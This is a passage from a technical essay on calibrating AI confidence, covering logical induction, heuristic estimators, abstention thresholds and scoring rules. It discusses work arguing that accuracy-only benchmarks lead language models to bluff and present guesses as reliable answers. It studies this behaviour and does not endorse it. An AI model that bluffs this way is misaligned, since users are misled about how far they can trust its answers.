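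Outcome indistinguishability is easier to apply to a fixed system, because someone can specify the size of the tests and the tolerance in advance. With ε = 0.01, Dwork and colleagues' construction gives a forecaster about 10,000 times as large as each test, up to a constant factor. A claim such as "no test of this size has an advantage above 1%" has a definite meaning for a single model, and one successful test refutes it. But the claim can be true even if the model makes poor use of its own computation, which may be far more than the tests use.

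### Stronger testers

A forecaster can pass every weak test and still fail a strong one badly. Hu and colleagues note that if the tests include all possible functions, the largest advantage equals the average distance between the forecast and the true probability. For a hard-core bit, a forecast of 1/2 is always 1/2 away from the truth, so the largest advantage is 1/2 when the tests are unlimited, even though it is negligible when they must be efficient. Whoever chose $x$ already knows the bit and can expose the forecaster at once, without a fast computer.

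This limits what calibration can guarantee, but the forecast is still useful. A person with no more computing power than the efficient tests can bet as if the bit were a fair coin without noticeable loss, but should not bet against whoever chose $x$.

Testers can also become stronger with more access to the forecaster. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board might receive only patients' files and outcomes, or it might also receive the program's predictions for those patients. It might be able to query the program about any patient, including invented ones. With the most access, it could read the program's code.

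The first two arrangements allow small forecasters, of the size given above. When tests can query the forecaster, the known construction needs a forecaster of size up to $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, where $q$ is the number of queries. Each correction must include a copy of the current forecaster for every query, so the size multiplies with each round. Giving tests access to the forecaster's code raises the bound much further.

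Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some of this extra cost is unavoidable. The argument resembles an instance checker, because the test uses the forecaster's answers to some questions to check its answers to harder ones. Suppose that some questions concern the number of triangles in a graph, and others the number of groups of four points that all link to one another. To count the groups of four, a tester can take each point in turn, ask for the number of triangles among its neighbours, add up the results and divide by four. The tester does little work, since the forecaster supplies the triangle counts. Repeating this for larger and larger groups forces the forecaster to solve problems that are far too hard for any of the testers to solve alone. (The actual questions ask for a single bit derived from each count, and the proof includes a way to correct occasional wrong answers.)

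The conclusion depends on another unproved assumption, that the time needed to count groups of $k$ linked points in an $n$-point graph grows at least as fast as $n^{\alpha k}$ for some constant α > 0. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted a related hypothesis about finding such groups with a total weight of zero. But Dwork and colleagues allow α to be any positive constant, so a small reduction in the exponent would not contradict their assumption. They also prove a weaker result from a safer assumption, that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no efficient randomised algorithm.

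An auditor who can query a prediction program can find faults that don't show up in a record of its past predictions, even with no more computing power. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those that courts use, should at least be able to query the programs.

New information can also reveal a forecaster's errors. A person's genome may identify them uniquely and still not show whether they will repay a loan. A forecaster that has only the genome could pass every test that uses the same data, then fail when a tester uses bank records. Someone can then add the records to the forecaster's input and resume the corrections. Each correction still brings the forecasts measurably closer to the true probabilities, so even if testers keep finding new data, only a limited number of discoveries can require a large correction.

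## Probabilities for a single question

The theories in the previous section describe averages over a distribution of questions, but a user often has only one question, which belongs to many distributions at once. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It appeared to be still open in early December 2026. It belongs with statements in number theory, with conjectures that have been open for more than 50 years and, once a user has put it to an AI model, with problems that this model has attempted.

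Suppose the model answers that the conjecture is true, and the user wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. Each row of the table counts earlier questions of one kind that the model answered "true" and that someone later settled. The numbers are invented.

| Goldbach's conjecture as | Settled cases | Model was right | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement in number theory | 10,000 | 9,200 | 92% |
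| A problem this model attempted | 500 | 390 | 78% |
| A conjecture open for 50 years | 200 | 130 | 65% |

Each of the three figures is calibrated over its own population, but someone who needs 75% confidence before relying on an answer would accept this one at 92% or 78% and reject it at 65%. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

Using only cases that fit all three descriptions may leave too few for a precise estimate. If there are five and the model was right about four, the estimate is 80%, but the data are compatible with any true rate from about 28% to 99%. Narrowing the class further eventually leaves only Goldbach's conjecture itself, for which the rate is 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. Multicalibration would make a forecaster calibrated on several classes at once, but it also needs enough settled cases in each. Kosoy's result that optimal estimators nearly agree doesn't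 help either, because they nearly agree only on average over one distribution and can differ widely on any sufficiently rare question.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replace the distribution with sequences of sentences and judge probabilities by whether anyone could make money by trading on them. In their imagined market, a share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner posts prices at which it must buy and sell, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day $n$ it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

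A *trader* is a program that sees the history of prices and chooses what to buy and sell on day $n$, within a time polynomial in $n$. The value of its holdings depends on which sentences are true, and that may still be unknown. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every *world* $W$, meaning an assignment of true and false to all sentences, that is logically consistent with the set $D_n$ of theorems published so far. If $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, the trader *exploits* the market when the set of values

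$$\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n\,\}$$

is bounded below but not above. In other words, its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the \$4.50 spent by day 9. From day 10 on, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market fails the criterion. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents. If a proof then appears that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares, which cost \$5, are worth at least \$10.

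Garrabrant and colleagues construct prices that meet the criterion by combining all efficient traders into one, giving less and less weight to traders later in the list. Each day they search for prices at which this combined trader gains almost nothing. Such prices exist only because they require trades to vary continuously with the price. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that always bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. If its orders have to change gradually, there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and so gains nothing.

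The criterion forces the prices to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can use. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists and running it on input $n$ takes $2^n$ days. The price on day $n$ of "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches \$1 as $n$ grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying cheap shares and wait for them to pay out. When the truth of a series of claims looks random to every efficient trader, the price approaches the fraction of those claims that are true. For claims that a very distant digit of π is 7, the price approaches 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits.

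This partly answers the objection. The claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to one sequence of claims that varies the input and to another that varies the output. Nobody has to choose between them, because the prices have to do well on every sequence that an efficient program can generate.

### Calibration along a sequence

The *recurring calibration* theorem concerns a sequence of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, each of which has a proof or a disproof. Let $T(\phi_i)$ be 1 if $\phi_i$ is provable and 0 if not. Choose a range of prices from $a$ to $b$, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the price of $\phi_i$ on day $i$ is well inside the range and 0 if it is outside, with a gradual change near the edges. If the prices keep returning to the range, so that the total weight is infinite, the weighted fraction of true sentences

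$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,T(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}$$

comes arbitrarily close to the range from $a$ to $b$ infinitely often. If the fraction settles down to a limit, the limit lies in that range.

The fraction of true sentences may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster are true if one extremely distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence. But each cluster contains more than 90% of the sentences so far, so the fraction that are true is above 90% after a true cluster and below 10% after a false one. It passes 50% on the way between the two, which is enough for the theorem, but most of the time the forecaster looks badly miscalibrated.

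Real questions can also be linked like this. Researchers had connected many hardness claims to the 3SUM and shortest-paths problems, and those claims failed together in October 2026. Someone who had given 95% to, say, 20 of them would have been wrong about all 20 at once, but that would not show whether 95% had been unreasonable.

A stronger theorem requires feedback. If an efficient program can determine whether each sentence in a subsequence is true before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one, the difference between the average probability and the fraction of true sentences shrinks to zero. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) has a similar result for another idealised predictor, which sees each outcome before it makes the next prediction. This feedback is missing when checking the answers is infeasible.

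Logical relations between answers can partly substitute for known correct answers. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) studies how far these relations can refute a claim of calibration. Suppose a system gives 70% to each of 100 conjectures and, when asked separately, 50% to the negation of each. Exactly 100 of these 200 claims are true, but the probabilities add up to 120, so the system cannot be calibrated. Reports of 70% and 30% would pass this test however many of the conjectures were true, so the test can never confirm that a system is calibrated.

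### No limit on the wait

All the theorems about logical induction describe what happens eventually. Changing every price on a logical inductor's first million days produces another logical inductor, so the criterion doesn't constrain the price of Goldbach's conjecture on any of those days.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a provable sentence's price to approach 1. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable sentence and every $b$, a day after which its price stays above $1 - 1/b$. Someone could then decide whether a given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a $b$ and a day after the formula's deadline on which the price is $1 - 1/b$ or less. If the sentence is not provable, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always finish, but no algorithm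 can decide provability for a theory that can describe arbitrary computations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

A user also cannot direct the algorithm to look for evidence about a chosen claim, as the philosopher David Corfield and the mathematician Mike Shulman point out in the comments on Yuan's (2016) post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*.

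Garrabrant and colleagues' first example of where this would be useful is the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million, and they ask how much this should raise confidence in the conjecture. The same question arose at the start of September 2026, when one mathematician and two AI systems lowered the bound from 246 to 240, 212 and finally 186 within four days, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！北大数学07级苏炜杰：很震撼* (2026). The conjecture was still unproved. A logical inductor would eventually learn how informative such results are, but the theory does not specify how far a fall from 246 to 186 should move the probability now.

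### Calibration without knowledge

Even when feedback is available, a long record of good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses probabilities partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, credit them with the first algorithms of this kind.

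In rough outline, a later method of Foster's lets the forecaster say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100%, and keeps a record of how often "yes" followed each forecast. If one forecast's record matches its stated probability exactly, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, since 0% can never have been too high and 100% can never have been too low, there must be two neighbours, such as 40% and 50%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of them at random, with probabilities set so that, whatever the answer, the expected damage to one record nearly cancels the expected improvement in the other. Over time, the calibration error falls to about the spacing between the allowed forecasts.

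This forecaster never reads the questions, so it would do as well on conjectures as on rain, provided someone told it the answers to earlier questions. It cannot tell a likely conjecture from an unlikely one, so users still need evidence of resolution. Logical induction is a stricter standard, because a trader who read the questions could exploit any simple pattern that such a forecaster missed.

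The coin flips are essential because an opponent who could see each forecast before fixing the outcome could choose "no" after every forecast of 50% or more and "yes" after every lower one. The sentence about its own price creates the same problem. *Weak calibration* avoids it as logical induction does, by replacing the sharp boundaries between groups of forecasts with gradual ones, and a forecaster can achieve it without randomness.

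Calibration becomes harder when each question has many possible answers. Let $d$ be the number of possible answers and $\varepsilon$ the precision, roughly the width of the groups of forecasts. Suppose an algorithm could reach a weak calibration error of $\varepsilon^c$, for some fixed $c > 0$ and every $\varepsilon$, in total time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Hazan and Kakade prove that it would lead to an efficient randomised method of finding approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games, where neither player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Computing equilibria is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and Hazan and Kakade consider it unlikely that all of PPAD has efficient randomised algorithms.

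In their proof, the calibration algorithm forecasts both players' moves, and each player responds almost optimally to the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, they match these responses on average. Some forecast is therefore close to a pair of strategies that are nearly best responses to each other, which is an approximate equilibrium. For a game with ten moves per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the proof needs extreme precision, with an ε of about $10^{-10}$, to guarantee a result within 0.1 of equilibrium.

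The result does not affect yes-or-no questions, since Foster's method needs very little computation for them. It matters more for a system that assigns probabilities to many possible answers and is claimed to be finely calibrated on any sequence of questions.

### Presuming independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, work from the content of the question instead of a record of other questions. Their basic rule applies when someone has estimates for the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ but knows nothing about how the two are related. They then estimate

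$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B),$$

and revise this if an argument shows a connection.

One example is the number of twin primes below a billion. A number near $x$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln x$. If the primality of $x$ and of $x+2$ were independent, both would be prime with probability about $1/(\ln x)^2$. Adding this up over all numbers below a billion gives an estimate of about 2.59 million pairs.

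But the two events are related. If $x$ is odd, so is $x+2$, so both are odd half the time instead of a quarter of the time, and the estimate doubles. If divisibility by 3 were independent for the two numbers, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The actual probability is 1/3, because $x$ must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The correction is therefore 1/3 divided by 4/9, or 3/4. Each larger prime has a similar correction.

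| Connection taken into account | Correction | Estimated pairs below a billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.59 million |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 5.19 million |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 3.89 million |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 3.65 million |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 3.55 million |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 0.966 | 3.425 million |

The actual number is 3,424,506, so the final estimate is within 0.03%. The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues do not expect even the best estimator to become more accurate with every valid argument.

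The estimated number of pairs grows without limit as the range grows, so the same reasoning gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1. It also makes Goldbach's conjecture look almost certain. An even number near a million can be split into two positive whole numbers in about 500,000 ways, and each split has about a 1 in 191 chance of consisting of two primes. That makes about 2,600 expected splits into two primes. The chance that there are none is below $10^{-1100}$, and it is even smaller for larger numbers.

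Such a figure is far more extreme than the 65% to 92% from the invented track records, because it leaves out the main risk, which is that a new argument will overturn the estimate. Suppose someone asks how many pairs of primes differ by 1. Presuming independence gives 2.59 million pairs below a billion and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues call this risk *defeasibility* and distinguish it from the uncertainty due to *chance*, which the estimate includes. They give no probability that an estimate will be overturned, and they state that the estimates need not be calibrated.

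To turn the estimate into a confidence report, we would therefore need to know how often arguments of this type fail, which again requires choosing a reference class. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. This figure measures how widely the method applies, but not how often it is right. They also warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they can't measure how easily someone could construct a spurious argument for a false conclusion.

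A *heuristic estimator* is an efficient program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and outputs a probability. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, including that its estimates add up as expected values do, respect proofs, and don't change when someone repeats an argument. Two others, which they state only informally, are that irrelevant arguments should make no difference and that the estimator should presume independence when no argument shows a connection. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their main open problem is to find one that accepts the intuitively valid arguments without accepting spurious ones.

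A later post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, shows how their approach differs from relying on a track record. The task is to estimate what share of the numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone factors 1,000 of them and finds that 530 do. With ordinary sampling, they would assume that the rest are similar and estimate 53%. With ARC's approach, they would presume that each unexamined number has a 50% chance of having an even number of prime factors, regardless of the results for the others. The 1,000 results would then barely affect the estimate, which would be 50.000003%.

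The post's author accepts that such an estimate could be badly wrong if the presumption fails, but expects that some further argument would then explain the failure and correct the estimate. This expectation, the *no-coincidence principle*, is a conjecture. ARC wants to use such estimators to predict rare failures of AI models without waiting for examples, but the author concedes that "mechanistic", ARC's term for them, still has no clear definition.

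### Questions that someone can settle

Kosoy is more restrictive. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime has a natural meaning because anyone can settle it within a time known in advance. Kosoy finds it much less clear that a meaningful probability exists for the claim that there are no odd perfect numbers. (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 is 1 + 2 + 3.) Finding an odd one could take any length of time, and if none exists, no direct check can confirm this. A proof would settle the bet only for people who are certain that its axioms are consistent. The problem is worse for the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, because the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. Kosoy therefore works only with distributional problems and assigns no probability to isolated claims like these.

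Like the conjecture that no odd perfect numbers exist, Goldbach's conjecture could be refuted by a single counterexample, but no finite amount of testing can confirm it. A user could instead ask whether a particular large even number is the sum of two primes, or whether someone will publish a proof of the conjecture that Lean accepts by the end of 2030. Both questions can be settled definitively, but neither has the same probability as the conjecture. The conjecture could easily be true and still have no proof by then.

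A bet that pays out when Lean accepts a proof also needs someone to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, and all six proof-checking programs in the test accepted its proof. The statement replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. In a separate check of 999,998 even numbers, this solution was wrong for all but one.

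Even questions that someone can settle require a choice of distribution. The right probability that a number is prime depends on where the number came from, as with the licence plates and the encryption keys.

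## Choosing between answering, abstaining and checking

Someone who has an answer, and a probability that it is right, must decide whether to use the answer, do without one, or check it first. At a given probability, the best choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer, and on how much time or money the check would take.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, "don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is at least 0 and less than 1. A system that is right with probability $p$ can expect

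$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is at least 0 exactly when $p \ge t$, so $t$ is the *confidence threshold* at which answering becomes as good as abstaining. An error costs 1 point if $t$ is 0.5, 3 points if it is 0.75 and 9 points if it is 0.9. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong choice among five options. That corresponds to a threshold of 0.2, so a blind guess gained nothing on average.

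C. K. Chow derived this kind of rule in 1957 for character-recognition machines that could reject a character instead of identifying it. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, translates the score into Chow's terms, with a loss of 1 for an error and $1-t$ for a rejection. Answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejection is better when $p$ is below $t$. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 1/2, so abstaining can help only if $t$ is above 1/2.

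Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate alone. Suppose that raising the threshold from 80% to 81% makes a system withdraw 20 answers. If its confidence is calibrated, about 4 of those answers were wrong. Adding up the same figure for every step from the threshold to 100% gives the expected number of errors among all the answers above the threshold. If $R(w)$ is the fraction of questions that the system rejects at threshold $w$, the error rate at threshold $t$ is

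$$E(t) = \int_t^1 (1-w)\,dR(w).$$

Calculating this doesn't require checking any answers, which would be very useful when checks are expensive. But the result is only as accurate as the calibration. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data, which worked better on remote-sensing images.

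When the threshold $t$ is 0, errors carry no penalty, so any answer with a chance of being right is better than "don't know". As $t$ approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, and any solver with a fixed, nonzero error rate eventually scores below 0. Only a solver that makes no errors can keep the same positive score at every threshold.

Of the 1,000 formulas in the second section, 10 have planted solutions. The guesser answers about 990 correctly. The errorless solver proves about 940 unsatisfiable and outputs ⊥ on the rest.

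| Threshold | Cost of an error | Guesser's average score | Errorless solver's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 0.999 | 999 | −9 | 0.94 |

The errorless solver becomes the better choice at a threshold of about 0.83. It outputs ⊥ on about 60 formulas, 10 of which have solutions, so "unsatisfiable" would be correct for about 83% of them. A user does better to replace each ⊥ with "unsatisfiable" if their threshold is lower than that, and to keep the ⊥ if it is higher. Making this choice requires knowing roughly how many formulas have planted solutions.

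### One probability for every threshold

Users with different thresholds can use the same calibrated probability. If a system gives an answer 80% confidence, someone with a threshold of 75% should use it and someone with a threshold of 90% should not. A score that averages over all thresholds rewards the system for reporting that probability accurately. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives such a score.

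They first rescale the points so that a correct answer always scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$. Answering is still the better choice exactly when the probability of being right is above $t$. Let $v$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The system states a confidence $p$, and its answer counts at every threshold up to $p$. At higher thresholds it counts as an abstention. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 have equal weight, the average score is

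$$\int_0^p (2v-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2pv - p^2 = v - (p-v)^2.$$

The score is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence $p$. If the real probability of being right is $q$, the expected score is $q^2 - (p-q)^2$, which is highest when $p = q$.

If a system is 90% confident but reports 70%, the outcome changes only at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where it abstains although answering would be better. Exaggerating also loses points, because the system then answers when abstaining would be better. Any weighting that leaves out no range of thresholds therefore gives a proper scoring rule. Wu and colleagues also try a weighting proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$, which concentrates on thresholds near 0 and 1 and produces a form of the logarithmic score.

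A test with only one threshold can miss large differences between forecasters. The table applies four thresholds to the licence-plate forecasters from the first section. Each forecaster answers "prime" or "not prime", whichever it considers more likely, or abstains if its confidence is below the threshold.

| Forecaster | $t$ = 0 | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0 |
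| Divides by 7 to 29 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Same divisions, overconfident | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Factors every number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At thresholds of 0 and 0.5, dividing by small primes doesn't help, because "not prime" is the more likely answer for every plate with or without the divisions. At 0.75 and 0.9, overconfidence does no harm, because 70% confidence is still too low to answer. No single column separates all four forecasters, but the average over all thresholds does.

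### Why language models guess

Most tests of AI models have a threshold of 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, still produce *hallucinations* (plausible but false statements). Their argument covers both stages of training.

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to false statements even if everything in the text is true. They relate generating statements to an easier-looking task, which is to tell true statements from false ones. Half of the statements in this task come from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Let $V$ be the set of true statements and $E$ the set of plausible falsehoods. Anyone can use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model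 would generate it with a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; 2 \times (\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model with no information about it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is true and 364 are false. Because 1/365 is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date and is wrong half the time. The formula then puts the rate of false dates at no less than 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

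The term δ measures a weak kind of calibration. It compares the total probability that the model assigns to its more likely statements with how often those statements occur in the training distribution. It does not involve the confidence that the model states in its answers. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better.

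For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20%, they expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of such facts. The inequality also covers questions that take too much computation to answer. If a cipher is secure, no efficient program can distinguish the right decryption of a message from a wrong one, so a model that answers every decryption request will almost always be wrong.

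A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of facts and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" whenever neither applies. It never hallucinates, but its output is a poor imitation of ordinary text. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are still avoidable.

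Later training could teach a model to abstain, but developers also want high scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. The model that abstains on the other 400 scores 600, and the one that guesses scores about 640. With a threshold of 0.5, where each error loses a point, the guesser would score about 280.

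Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine of them give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses AI models to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains false claims. AI graders also sometimes accept wrong answers, which makes bluffing more attractive.

This is good evidence about how the tests work, but weaker evidence about why models hallucinate. The paper reprints OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The plots fit the argument but don't show that scoring rules caused the change. Vempala, one of the four researchers, called the work "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

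### Stating the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$ and states the penalty for a wrong answer. They suggest thresholds such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2 points, but the formula gives 3.) They want to add this instruction to the main tests that developers already use. They argue that a separate test for hallucinations would have little effect while most other tests still reward guessing.

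Without a stated threshold, a model that often abstains can do better under one penalty for wrong answers and a model that rarely abstains under another, so developers would have to guess which penalty applied. If each question states its threshold, one model can do best at all of them by answering only when its probability of being right is above that threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. A tester can look for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

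In 2026 *Nature* published a version by the same four researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Jiang, it again proposes tests that state the penalty for a wrong answer. *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the accompanying code, describes asking four leading models 4,326 factual questions with different instructions about abstaining.

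*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects that neither calibration nor abstention can correct errors that come from a wrong internal model of the world. This is true, and it matters most for someone who needs an answer. But the scoring rule already accounts for this, because abstaining earns nothing and a better-informed system will therefore score higher. The rule is meant to stop a system from presenting guesses as reliable answers, which is useful even if the system becomes no better informed.

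In practice, it can also be hard to get a model to respond to the threshold. Wu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a random threshold in each prompt and a matching penalty for errors. The model's refusals barely depended on the threshold. It refused too often even at 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at 1. This was a preliminary experiment on one small model, so larger models might do better. Wu and colleagues then had the model state a probability and used a separate rule to compare it with the threshold.

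Stated probabilities have drawbacks too. Kalai and colleagues point out that they can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain" that someone's birthday is March 7th. The same correct answer can also be phrased in a huge number of ways. But when an answer takes a lot of time or money to check, a stated probability has a clear advantage, because the user can also use it to decide whether to check it.

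Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") are too few, since some errors do far more harm than others. Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does in each application, but they consider this impractical for a general test. A user making a particular decision can often choose a more suitable penalty, because they have some idea of how much an error would harm them.

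### Paying for a check

Suppose that a user can pay $c$ points for a check that establishes whether the proposed answer is right. If it is, they use it and score 1. If it is wrong, they discard it and score 0. They pay for the check either way, so the three choices have these expected scores:

- **Answering:** $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$
- **Abstaining:** $0$
- **Checking:** $p - c$

Checking beats abstaining if $p > c$. It beats answering if its price is lower than the expected cost of an error, $(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$. Together, these conditions give

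$$c < p < 1 - \frac{c(1-t)}{t}.$$

If $t$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.2, checking is best for any confidence between 0.2 and 0.978. These values could describe a case where a correct answer is worth \$10,000, an error costs \$90,000 and an expert charges \$2,000 for a check.

| Confidence | Answer | Abstain | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −\$80,000 | \$0 | −\$1,000 | Abstain |
| 50% | −\$40,000 | \$0 | \$3,000 | Check |
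| 95% | \$5,000 | \$0 | \$7,500 | Check |
| 99% | \$9,000 | \$0 | \$7,900 | Answer |

The threshold of 0.9 only determines whether to answer or abstain. An answer with 95% confidence is above it, but it is still worth paying to check.

As the cost of checking, $c$, rises, the range in which checking beats both answering and abstaining shrinks from both ends towards $t$. It disappears when $c$ reaches $t$.

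| Threshold | Check if $c$ = 0.2 | Check if $c$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% to 80% | Never |
| 0.75 | 20% to 93.3% | 60% to 80% |
| 0.9 | 20% to 97.8% | 60% to 93.3% |
| 0.99 | 20% to 99.8% | 60% to 99.4% |

If checking an answer takes no effort, which is nearly true for a factorisation, the user should check at every confidence between 0 and 1.

A check is worth at most $p$ points if the confidence $p$ is below the threshold $t$, and $(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ points if it is above. With a threshold of 0.9, a check is worth up to 0.5 points for an answer with 50% confidence, 0.9 points at 90% and 0.09 points at 99%. A user who can check only one of these answers should therefore choose the one with 90% confidence. Answering and abstaining have the same expected score there, so knowing the truth helps most.

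Yes-or-no questions are slightly different, because proving "yes" wrong also proves "no" right. A conclusive check then always leads to a correct answer and scores $1-c$, whatever the confidence was. Such a check beats abstaining if it deducts less than 1 point, and it beats answering without checking if $p < 1 - c(1-t)$. For a threshold of 0.9 and a deduction of 0.2, the upper limit on confidence for checking is 98%, almost the same as before, but there is no lower limit.

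An unreliable check can be worse than none. Suppose that it accepts every right answer but also lets through a fraction β of wrong ones. Its expected score is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\beta\,\frac{t}{1-t} - c.$$

If an answer has 50% confidence, the threshold is 0.9 and checking deducts 0.2 points, a perfect check is worth 0.3 points after the deduction. If the check misses 5% of wrong answers, its value falls to 0.075 points. If it misses 10%, its value falls to −0.15 points, and abstaining is better.

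All these calculations also assume that $p$ is calibrated. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence for a group of answers, but only 90% of them are right. With the same threshold and deduction for checking, the user will accept these answers unchecked, expecting an average score of 0.9, but will average 0. Checking them would have averaged 0.7. Following the rule also keeps the user from discovering the overconfidence, because they never check answers reported at 99%.

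### Learning when to abstain

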